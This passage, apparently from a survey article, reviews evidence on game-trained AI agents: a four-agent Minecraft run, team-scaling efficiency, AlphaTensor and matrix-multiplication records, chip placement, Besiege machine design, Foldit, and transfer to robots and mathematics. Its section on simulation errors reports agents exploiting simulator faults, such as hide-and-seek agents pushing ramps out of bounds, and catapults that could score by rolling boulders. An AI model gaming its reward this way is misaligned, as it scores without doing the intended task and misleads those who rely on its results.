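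The four agents exchanged only 229 chat messages, about one every seven minutes, during a run that lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and included 605 deaths. They also coordinated through shared notes and code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands, and all four later used a function that avoided it, in a total of 655 programs. When another agent drowned while carrying the twelve items needed to open the last portal, that agent and a teammate told a third exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

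This single run on Easy difficulty was Faldor and colleagues' first attempt, so they did not pick it from a series of failures, but one success can't show how reliable the set-up is. The agents received structured game data instead of images, including the positions of blocks hidden behind rock and the dragon's internal state, and ready-made software planned their routes. Gemini 4 Argon is also a general coding model with extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft.

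The human record for finishing the game in a random world is under seven minutes, less than a two-hundredth of the agents' time. But the run shows that a few copies of a general model can keep a joint plan going for more than a day without anyone assigning their roles. It is unclear whether working as a team helped, because Faldor and colleagues did not report how long one agent would have taken alone.

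### Do extra agents help?

A simple measure of what extra agents contribute is *efficiency*. If one agent takes *T*₁ hours and *n* agents take *T*ₙ hours on the same task, the efficiency is

*T*₁ / (*n* · *T*ₙ)

An efficiency of 1 means that *n* agents finish *n* times as fast as one. If one agent needs 100 hours and four agents need 30, the efficiency is 100 / (4 × 30), or about 0.83. If a hundred agents need 5 hours, the efficiency is 100 / (100 × 5), or 0.2. The hundred agents finish much sooner but use 500 agent-hours for a job that takes one agent 100.

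The closest available single-agent time for Minecraft comes from a community project. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon in 3 hours and 56 minutes on Normal difficulty and died once. Dividing that time by the Gemini team's total of 109 agent-hours gives a very low efficiency of 0.04, but the comparison is unfair because the Claude agent was a different model and had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents had to write their own. The result does suggest that good tools can matter more than three additional players.

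Efficiency usually falls as a group grows, even if communication costs nothing, because some steps have to wait for others. Nobody can smelt iron before someone has mined it. If a fraction *p* of the work can go on in parallel, *Amdahl's law* limits the speedup to

*T*₁ / *T*ₙ = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents finish at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and ten thousand at most ten times as fast. Ten thousand agents can reach an efficiency of 0.5 only if no more than about one ten-thousandth of the work is sequential. Very large groups are worth using only for tasks that can be divided almost completely among agents, or that have to be done quickly, even if inefficiently.

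Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this law by giving each team of up to five language-model agents 20 programming tasks. Teams gained most when the tasks were largely independent, and almost nothing when most tasks depended on earlier ones. With tasks assigned in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files or started work that depended on unfinished parts, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, agents that chose their own tasks spent less time waiting, because quick agents could take over work from slow ones.

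Whether a team also achieves better results depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In financial analysis, where agents could study different sources and a coordinator combined their findings, success rose by 80.8%. In PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, success fell by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could see both. Averaged across all tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

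Kim and colleagues also found that the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the team. Their fitted formula is

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for a single agent in the experiments. For ten thousand agents it would give more than 21 million. That is not a serious forecast, as the largest team they tested had nine members, but it shows why a huge group could not simply copy the habits of a small one.

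In the experiments, teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had less. This is the right way to test whether a team uses its resources well. However, it may underestimate what a team can do when someone is willing to pay for more computing with every extra agent, as the organiser of a ten-thousand-agent project presumably would be.

Copies of one model have a further weakness, which is that they tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with an *effective team size*. If the answers of *N* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

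*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.01, ten thousand agents would be worth about 99. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies that debated with each other produced no more variety of answers than a single agent. Mixing different models helped, while changing how the agents communicated did not. The result matters most when agents look for an answer together. Thirty copies carrying stone to thirty different places don't need to disagree to be useful.

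These are all studies of small teams, and there is little systematic work on how size, communication and performance affect each other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) makes this point about software development and cites several earlier studies in which the gains levelled off or fell as teams grew. Larger groups exist outside experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages in a single incident, but the volume of messages does not measure how efficiently the agents worked together.

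### What would exceed a human organisation

People in armies and airlines coordinate thousands of others every day, and player alliances in EVE Online have brought thousands of people into a single battle. An agent that led ten thousand players to finish a project would therefore be remarkable but not superhuman.

The agent would have to coordinate a group more efficiently than the best human leaders could coordinate an equivalent one. Both groups would need the same number of players, with similar skill, tools and time, and the human leaders would need their usual staff and software. Since *T*₁ and *n* are then the same for both groups, the ratio of their efficiencies is the inverse ratio of their times. If the human-led group takes 10 hours and the agent-led group takes 6, the agent-led group is 1.67 times as efficient. The faster group wins only if it also does the job equally well.

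Many projects for ten thousand players are impossible for one, so they have no *T*₁. A smaller group of *n*₀ players can serve as the baseline instead:

(*n*₀ · *T*ₙ₀) / (*n* · *T*ₙ)

If 100 players need 50 hours and 10,000 need 2, the larger group's efficiency relative to the smaller is 5,000 / 20,000 player-hours, or 0.25. Measuring this at several sizes for both kinds of leadership would show whether efficiency falls less under the agent as groups grow. An advantage that appeared only in groups much larger than any the agent had practised with would be particularly good evidence, because practice with smaller groups could not easily explain it.

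Speed is the most plausible reason why no human organisation could match the agent. A human hierarchy has to pass reports up through its layers and orders back down, whereas an agent might read ten thousand reports at once and send every player a different instruction within seconds. If a task changed so fast that everyone needed new orders every few seconds, human leaders could not keep up without software. Navigation apps already give individual directions to huge numbers of drivers, so the human limit would have to include leaders who used similar software.

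## Designing structures beyond human skill

An agent that directs ten thousand players has to predict how they will react to its orders, including whether they will misunderstand them or change sides. Designing a bridge avoids this difficulty, and researchers can test the same design as often as they like. But the number of possible structures is enormous, and the score has to be accurate even for structures that nobody has seen before.

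An agent can practise the design problem itself (*direct training*), or train on other games and then attempt the design problem as a new task (*transfer*). Only transfer would support the claim that game-trained agents generalise, but direct training has produced the best designs so far.

### How a design problem becomes a game

A design problem becomes a game when it has a state, a set of moves and a score. For a bridge, the state is the set of parts placed so far, a move adds, removes or changes a part, and the score might be the load the finished bridge can carry divided by its weight. These choices limit what an agent can discover. If the only moves are to add straight beams, no agent will find a stone arch, however long it trains. If the score ignores cost, the highest-scoring design may be too expensive to build.

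Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, made such a game out of Besiege, a commercial game about building machines from standard parts. A machine starts from a single block. Each move names a new part, the existing part to attach it to, and the face where the two meet. There are 27 kinds of part, including wheels, hinges, springs and weights. A simulator then runs the machine, and the score used in training is

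*R* = *v* × *P*

where *v* is 1 for a valid machine and 0 for an invalid one, such as a machine whose parts overlap badly. *P* measures performance, for example the distance the machine travels.

Whether an agent can design anything may depend on the form of its moves. Zhang and colleagues also asked five language models to give each part's position and rotation as coordinates, which is how Besiege stores machines. Three of the five produced no valid machine in eight attempts. When the same three models attached parts to one another instead, they produced three, four and eight valid machines. A good result may therefore depend as much on the person who chose the moves as on the agent.

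### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

Direct training has produced at least one design, an algorithm rather than a physical structure, that beat everything people had found. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can split each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and apply the method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. More than fifty years later, 49 was still the record for methods that work on blocks in this way.

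*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game for an agent called AlphaTensor. The game's state is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, which records which products of entries from the matrices *A* and *B* belong in each entry of the answer *C*. For 2×2 matrices, the array starts with eight 1s, one for each product that the ordinary method computes, and 0s everywhere else.

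For each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and subtracts

*u*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ × *w*ₖ

from every cell (*i*, *j*, *k*). Such a move corresponds to a single multiplication. The list *u* gives the weights for a sum of entries of *A*, *v* does the same for *B*, and *w* determines how much of the product of these two sums goes into each entry of *C*. The player loses a point per move and finishes when every cell is 0. The moves then spell out a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move.

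As in chess, good play can look bad for several moves. Strassen's method, for example, includes the product (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂), which goes into both *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂. As a move, it clears two of the eight 1s but puts −1 into six cells that were 0. The array now has twelve non-zero cells instead of eight, yet six more moves can clear it, for a total of seven. Removing one 1 at a time would take eight.

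The 4×4 game is much larger, with about 280 trillion possible moves each turn even in a version that uses only 0s and 1s. AlphaTensor uses a search like AlphaZero's, but considers only a sample of moves suggested by its network. Fawzi and colleagues also made practice examples by adding up random moves to produce arrays whose solutions they already knew.

AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's algorithm. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49. It set records for ordinary numbers at other sizes, such as 76 multiplications instead of 80 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix.

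#### What AlphaTensor learned across sizes

Fawzi and colleagues trained one agent on all matrix sizes up to five rows and columns, picking a size at random for each game. All sizes shared the same network weights, so a trick learned on one could help with another. AlphaZero used the same training method for chess and Go but did not share weights between them. However, Fawzi and colleagues' agent trained on every size in that range. For larger matrices, they mostly combined algorithms for small ones, which is a human method of scaling up.

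AlphaTensor's 47 therefore meets the superiority condition against the human limit of 2022, but not the newness condition.

#### Later records

People soon improved on some of AlphaTensor's results. Its method for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 used 96 multiplications, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that used 95.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the next advance on 4×4 matrices. The AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and builds on the better versions. For matrices, it improved a program that searches numerically for algorithms, and that program found one with 48 multiplications. The algorithm requires complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

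Mathematicians then found a version of the 48-multiplication method that doesn't use complex numbers, presented in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). The paper also converts AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix into one that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) aims to make the 48-multiplication method more accurate.

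| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 64 | Any number system |
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | Any number system |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Versions without complex numbers, from 2025 | 48 | Systems in which one can divide by 2, such as fractions |

The last row excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where division by 2 is impossible, so the later methods do not replace AlphaTensor's.

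Using fewer multiplications does not necessarily reduce the total work, because additions take time too. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a method with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. Applied repeatedly to ever smaller blocks of an *n*×*n* matrix, it needs roughly 7.375 × *n*^2.792 operations in total, while a common form of Strassen's method needs roughly 6 × *n*^2.807. The new method's smaller exponent means it needs fewer operations for large enough matrices, but by this estimate *n* must exceed about a million, which means a matrix with a trillion entries. Whether the new method is better therefore depends on whether methods are scored on multiplications or on all operations.

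AlphaEvolve also weakens the case for crediting such discoveries to game training, because it reached 48 multiplications with general-purpose language models that had not practised AlphaTensor's game. AlphaTensor shows that playing a suitable game can lead to designs that surpass human ones, but evidently other methods can too.

### Chip placement and the dispute over it

Matrix algorithms are easy to check, because anyone can multiply out the formulas. Superiority is much harder to establish for computer chips, because a chip design has many competing goals and rival programs already exist.

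A chip contains many large components, mostly blocks of memory, and designers have to arrange them so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained an agent to place these components one at a time. Other software then placed the smaller components, and the agent lost points for long wires and crowding. The agent first practised on other chip layouts, then trained further on a new one. It reached good results sooner when it had practised on more layouts.

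The agent applied what it had learned from earlier chip design problems to a new one of the same kind, then practised on that new problem. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power consumption, performance and area.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's published code with other placement programs. Commercial software generally did better, and so did *simulated annealing* in most comparisons. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help, along with some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck. If these results are right, the agent may have beaten human designers but not what designers could achieve with the best available software, which is the relevant human limit.

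Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the agent's practice on other layouts, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. They also noted that Google had used the agent's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips.

The lack of practice on earlier layouts is a serious objection, since the original paper presented learning from them as a main advantage. But manufacturing the layouts shows only that they are good enough to use, not that another program would have done worse on the same chips. The most informative comparison would run all the programs on Google's recent designs with equal computing power, but outsiders don't have those designs.

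### Building with more blocks than in training

Researchers have also trained agents to build with simulated blocks, which makes it easy to test them on larger tasks than they trained on. *Structured agents for physical construction* (Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) describes tasks resembling children's play, in which an agent has to match a target arrangement, stack blocks to connect objects, or build a shelter over an object without letting the structure fall.

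Agents did better, and generalised better to larger scenes, when they represented the scene as objects and the relations between them and chose actions in terms of those objects. Unlike an instruction to move to a certain point on the screen, "put this block on that one" means the same thing with five blocks as with fifty. On the hardest tasks, agents that searched ahead also did better than those that acted directly.

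In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Li, Jabri and colleagues trained a simulated robot to stack six blocks. Without further training, it also built taller towers and pyramids. The robot generalised beyond its training in both size and shape, but the task is far below the limit of human skill.

A block-building agent has outperformed people in one comparison. Hamrick, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Inductive Bias for Physical Construction in Humans and Machines*, asked people and an agent to stabilise a tower by gluing together as few pairs of blocks as they could. But the agent had trained on this task, and the participants were not engineers with software for calculating forces, so the result sets a low value of *H*.

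All of these agents trained on building tasks. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a closer test of transfer, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Teams of hiders and seekers played against each other in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, yet the hiders learned to build shelters.

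Baker and colleagues then trained these agents on five new tasks, two of which involved construction. The agents learned to arrange boxes according to a plan faster than agents without hide-and-seek experience, and ended with a higher score. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than the inexperienced agents, and ended at the same level. This is surprising, since the hiders had practised building shelters. The agents may have learned how to hide from seekers rather than a general idea of a shelter. Even the box-arranging result shows only that play in one game can speed up later learning.

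### Buildings in Minecraft

More recent building tests mostly use general-purpose language models, which can attempt an unfamiliar design from a written description. *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such models on about 4,000 Minecraft tasks, including buildings, interiors and questions about shapes. For the building tasks, a model had to write a three-dimensional grid of numbers, each standing for a type of block.

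GPT-4o had the best overall score, 41 out of 100. This overstates the quality of its designs, because its 7.3 out of 10 on questions about everyday spatial common sense raised the average. It scored 3.3 for planning a building from a description and picture, 4.8 for following block-by-block instructions, and 2.7 for creative design. In a sample of 50 creative tasks, it scored 4.35 on easy buildings, 2.95 on medium ones and 0.10 on hard ones. Models often described a sensible plan but failed to turn it into a correct grid.

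These models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the scoring system could not establish that they had surpassed people. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored pictures of most of the buildings. In the planning task, its instructions set the human-made reference building at 8 out of 10, so a 9 would mean only that GPT-4.1 rated the model's building above the reference. Its scores matched human ratings fairly well on 50 samples (a correlation of 0.76), but few of the models' buildings were good enough to test whether it scores excellent work accurately.

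Wei and colleagues proposed testing about ten experienced Minecraft builders but reported no results from them. Their benchmark is also a weak test of engineering, since most Minecraft blocks stay in the air without support.

*CraftUtopia* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) reports much higher success on a narrower task. The system starts with a single picture of a building, which ready-made software turns into a 3D model and then into blocks. A language model writes the exact construction plan. A manager agent divides the site into regions, foremen plan the work in each, and workers place the blocks. All the agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

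CraftUtopia completed a pyramid, Beijing's Temple of Heaven and China's National Centre for the Performing Arts in all five trials. MINDcraft, an earlier framework for Minecraft agents, finished the pyramid in two of five trials and never finished the other two buildings, although it received complete blueprints. CraftUtopia built the arts centre 3.9 times as fast with six workers as with one, a parallel efficiency of 0.65. Workers also put up scaffolding to reach high places and removed it afterwards, without being told to.

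CraftUtopia shows good progress in carrying out a design. But human architects produced the design, so even a perfect copy of the Temple of Heaven could only equal the original. Fu and colleagues also did not compare the system with human builders.

### Machines in Besiege

Besiege suits the question better because the simulator runs each machine and can reward one that outperforms every human design. Zhang and colleagues compared several language models with an experienced player with near-expert building skill.

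| Task | Best score by any model | Player's average | Player's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying (height) | 39.2 | 256.2 | 568.1 |
| Delivering a stone (distance) | 45.8 | 88.8 | 214.8 |
| Jumping (successes out of 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lifting (successes out of 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The player's best flying machine rose more than 14 times as high as the models' best. The ties in jumping and lifting are uninformative because both tasks stop at ten successes. One player is also a weak estimate of *H*. Besiege has a large community of builders, so the true gap is probably wider.

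Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. Codex 5.5, a recent coding agent from OpenAI, built cars that travelled up to 48.6 units, compared with 41.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its best catapult scored 6.6, compared with Gemini's 18.2. A program that made random legal changes and kept the best results reached 5.7 at one stage of the same test. *BuildArena* (2025), another benchmark based on Besiege, also reports that frontier models fall short at engineering construction.

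Zhang and colleagues also compared the language-model agents with 57 people who had little experience. The participants watched a ten-minute introduction, practised for twenty minutes and had up to 90 minutes to build. They beat the agents at throwing a boulder and did about as well on average at delivering a stone. People often abandoned a failing mechanism and started again, whereas the agents tended to keep adjusting their first idea. Advice from a model seemed to make people explore less too. Participants who had read a design plan by Gemini mentioned 1.55 types of structure on average, compared with 2.18 for those who had not.

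#### Does practice with one machine help with another?

Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, in Besiege. They first taught it to imitate 9,982 machines designed by Gemini, then used reinforcement learning on either cars or catapults. Finally, they tested it on a design task it had not practised during reinforcement learning. The scores below come from 50 attempts at each task.

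| Training | Cars: average | Cars: best | Catapults: average | Catapults: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.97 | 19.10 | 0.06 | 2.41 |
| Imitation only | 4.67 | 20.23 | 0.11 | 5.54 |
| Imitation, then practice on the same task | 5.05 | 45.72 | 0.14 | 7.14 |
| Practice on the other task | 4.57 | 43.70 | 0.13 | 5.36 |

The model that practised building catapults built a car that went more than twice as far as the best car from either the base model or the model trained only by imitation. This is the most direct evidence here that practice with one kind of machine can help with another. Perhaps the model learned something general about attaching parts firmly.

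The evidence is still weak. The best score depends on a single machine out of 50, the averages barely changed, and only 28 of the 50 cars were valid, compared with 46 for the base model. In the other direction, practice with cars gave no visible advantage with catapults over imitation alone. Both tasks also use the same game and parts. None of these cars went further than the best one by Codex, which had no such training in Besiege.

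Reinforcement learning also made the catapult designs more alike. The number of changes needed to turn one machine's tree of parts into another's, a measure of variety, fell from 10.9 early in training to 2.4 at the end, compared with 15.7 for catapults designed by people. The training mostly improved existing mechanisms and rarely found new ones. That might be enough to beat people at designing a familiar type of bridge, but it would make an unfamiliar type less likely. The narrowing is not inevitable, since AlphaTensor found thousands of different algorithms for some matrix sizes.

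### Scoring a structure no person could design

Engineers could judge a bridge unlike any they had designed by combining a mathematical bound, a simulation and a physical test, because each can reveal problems that the others miss.

#### Proof

Engineers can sometimes prove how little material any structure would need. In 1904 the engineer Anthony Michell derived a limit for frames made of straight bars. Suppose the material can safely carry a stress of *σ*. Imagine stretching the space around the frame slightly, while the supports stay fixed, so that no line changes length by more than a fraction *e*. If the loads do work *W* during this imagined movement, then the volume *V* of material must satisfy

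*V* ≥ *W* / (*σe*)

The work *W* done by the loads must equal the work done in stretching and compressing the bars. A bar of length *L* and cross-section *A* carries a force of at most *σA* and changes length by at most *eL*, so it contributes at most *σeAL* to this work. Adding up the bars gives *W* ≤ *σeV*, where *V* is their total volume.

A load of 100,000 newtons, about the weight of ten small cars, hangs five metres below a ceiling from steel that can carry 200 million newtons per square metre. If everything stretches downwards by 1%, the load moves 0.05 metres and does 5,000 joules of work. The minimum volume of steel is therefore 5,000 / (200,000,000 × 0.01), or 0.0025 cubic metres, which is 2.5 litres. A straight rod uses exactly that much, so no agent can design a support that uses less.

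Real bridges also have to carry their own weight and resist buckling and wind, so even the best design may need much more material than the lower bound. But if an agent's bridge came within 2% of the bound and the best human design within 20%, engineers would know that the agent had found most of the possible saving. If the human design were already within 2%, an agent could save almost no material.

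#### Simulation and its errors

Choosing the best of many simulated designs also selects for errors in the simulator, even if those errors are random. Suppose 10,000 bridges can each carry exactly 100 tonnes, and the simulator's estimates vary randomly around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The highest estimate will be about 139 tonnes, although that bridge is no stronger than the others. This overestimate grows as the agent tries more designs.

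Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it rewards an agent for repeatedly exploiting errors in the simulator. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a well-documented example. Seekers used ramps to climb over the hiders' walls, and both sides learned tricks that would not work with real ramps. Some hiders used a fault in how the simulator handled contact between objects to push the ramps out of the playing area. Some seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air.

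An agent can also score well without doing the intended task, even when the simulated physics is correct. Zhang and colleagues anticipated that a catapult could gain distance by rolling or carrying its boulder. They surrounded the building area with a wall, and during reinforcement learning they gave no reward unless the boulder rose above three metres. Such safeguards work only against tricks that somebody has thought of, so unusual designs with very high scores need closer inspection.

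#### Physical tests and the human limit in Foldit

Researchers can use the protein-design game Foldit to measure what people can design, and then check the results in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. In *De Novo Protein Design by Citizen Scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave Foldit players a fully stretched-out chain. The players had to design a folded shape and a sequence of molecules that would fold into it, and the game scored their designs with a simulation.

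At first, a high score did not guarantee a realistic protein, so the researchers repeatedly studied the top-scoring designs and improved the game. They then had 146 of the players' designs made in bacteria, and 56 of them (38%) dissolved properly and formed stable folded proteins. These 56 covered 20 overall shapes, including one not seen in natural proteins. The researchers determined the detailed structures of four, and all were nearly identical to the players' models.

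This experiment gives a much better estimate of human ability than five minutes of practice by volunteers. The players had design software, plenty of time and the chance to learn from one another, and the final score came from real proteins. People now have far better protein-design software, so the 38% success rate is not a permanent limit. The experiment measured how often designs worked and how varied they were, not whether players could solve the hardest possible design problem. An agent with a 60% success rate would be more reliable than the players of 2019, but it might reach that rate by designing only easy shapes.

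## Carrying game skills to tasks outside games

Foldit players' designs worked as real proteins because researchers had built and revised the game around real chemistry. Ordinary games such as Snake or Grand Theft Auto are not tied so closely to real tasks. If an agent learns anything from them that it can use elsewhere, it is more likely to be a movement skill, such as steering towards what it sees, or a reasoning habit, such as checking every reply an opponent could make before choosing a move. Researchers have tested the transfer of movement skills on robots and the transfer of reasoning habits mostly on mathematics problems.

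### From keystrokes to robot arms

A recording of play can include the screen images and the player's key presses and mouse movements, all with exact times. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) turned such recordings into long sequences of events and trained a model to imitate the players by predicting each action from what came before it. They hope the link it learns between seeing and acting will be useful to a robot. Recording play takes much less work than recording robot movements. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games in a month, whereas a robot dataset of similar size took 50 people a year.

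Most gameplay videos online don't include the keystrokes, so Choi and colleagues trained another model to infer them. This model looks at the images just before and just after each action. If the view swings to the right, for example, the player probably moved the mouse right. Looking a tenth of a second ahead raised its accuracy on key presses from 39% to 73% across six games. The model then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube videos, presumably with many errors.

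*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Shan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to adapt a game-trained model to a robot arm. The researchers keep the weights from game training and train the model further on recordings of the robot doing its tasks. Because the arm isn't controlled by a keyboard, the model stops predicting keys and returns to its original output for robot movements. It plans 50 small movements, carries out the first eight and then looks again. It never learns to translate key presses into arm movements, so anything that carries over from games must do so through the shared weights.

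Choi and colleagues compared three versions of InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. All three trained on the same robot tasks, but only two had trained on games first.

| Test (success rate) | No game training | 259 hours of human play | Human play and YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
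| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, putting a cube in a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The paper's summary presents 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS as the results of one model, but they come from different versions. The version with the best LIBERO score gained nothing in navigation. More than 80% of its gain on LIBERO came from just one of the four task groups, the tasks with many steps, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The test on the real robot arm is weak evidence because each version made only 30 attempts, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three attempts and could easily be luck.

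Shan and colleagues trained a different model, designed to control robots, on 223 hours of the same recordings. Game training raised its success rate on LIBERO from 85.9% to 90.6% across 2,000 attempts. This supports the basic finding, but most of the gain came from simpler tasks, and success on the tasks with many steps rose by only 2.4 percentage points. The model also got worse at 10 of the 40 tasks. It put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24, down from 42.

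In both studies, the game-trained model did better overall on LIBERO than the same model without game training, so both satisfy the attribution inequality there. But the game-trained models also had more training in total, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the games from that of the extra training. Both studies only partly meet the newness condition, because the robot tasks are very unlike the games but the models practised them before the test. The results therefore support the weaker claim that game training helps later learning. Neither study meets the superiority condition, because people can easily put a cube in a box or a mug on a plate.

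### General Intuition's robot

General Intuition claims that one of its game-trained models steered a four-legged robot after only eight minutes of real-world data. The company grew out of Medal, a service where players upload clips of their games, according to Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*. It therefore has access to far more gameplay than Choi and colleagues could record.

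In September 2026 the company raised another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion. In *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, Takahashi (2026) quotes its chief executive, Pim de Witte, as saying that the company's models have trained on billions of videos labelled with actions and can act in real time in places they have never seen. He also argues that the clips contain many rare events, such as car crashes, that real-world data seldom includes. That is a sensible reason to train on games, but neither the argument nor the investment measures how well the robot performed.

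Judging the claim requires knowing how far the robot walked, over what ground, how often a person had to step in, and what the model controlled. Many four-legged robots have their own software for balance and leg movements. If this one did, the model only had to choose a direction and speed, which is very similar to moving a character in a game.

Even if the account is accurate, the model needed eight minutes of data to adapt to the robot, so it did not control it zero-shot. Attributing the result to game training would require a comparison with a model that had the same eight minutes of data but no game training. The claim also doesn't suggest that the model exceeds human ability, since people can already steer such robots by remote control.

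### Teaching a language model to reason with games

A language model can write out its reasoning before each move, so training on games might improve how it reasons about other things. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested this with noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple negotiation over resources. The model played against itself and, like the Generals.io agent, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but a win reinforced its written reasoning as well as its moves. After 400 rounds of training, the researchers tested the model on mathematics and science questions, with no further training.

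One side often has an advantage, such as moving first in noughts and crosses. The researchers therefore subtract the average result *b* for that game and side from the actual result *R*, and train on

*A* = *R* − *b*

If the first player averages +0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the side with the advantage. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

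Case-by-case analysis is one skill from the poker game that might carry over to mathematics. A player who has the lowest card and faces a bet will lose one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is better. Working through cases separately is also a common way to solve an equation. When Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning late in training, they found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations transferred much less, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

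The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

| Model | Before game training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
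| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All five models improved after self-play, which satisfies the attribution inequality. The task was newer here than in the robot case, because the models did not practise mathematics between playing the games and taking the test. It was not entirely new, though, because the base models had already read a great deal of mathematics.

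#### Snake and rotating objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two visual games. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves, and in a puzzle it had to decide whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The resulting model, ViGaL, averaged 50.6 across three tests of mathematics with pictures, up from 47.7 before the training. This was slightly better than the 50.1 of MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model that another team had trained on mathematics. ViGaL's geometry score rose from 44.8 to 57.1.

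The training method mattered a lot in both studies. When Xie and colleagues trained the model to imitate good Snake moves instead of using reinforcement learning, its mathematics score fell to 38.0. SIMA 2, which also learned largely by imitation, lost some mathematical ability.

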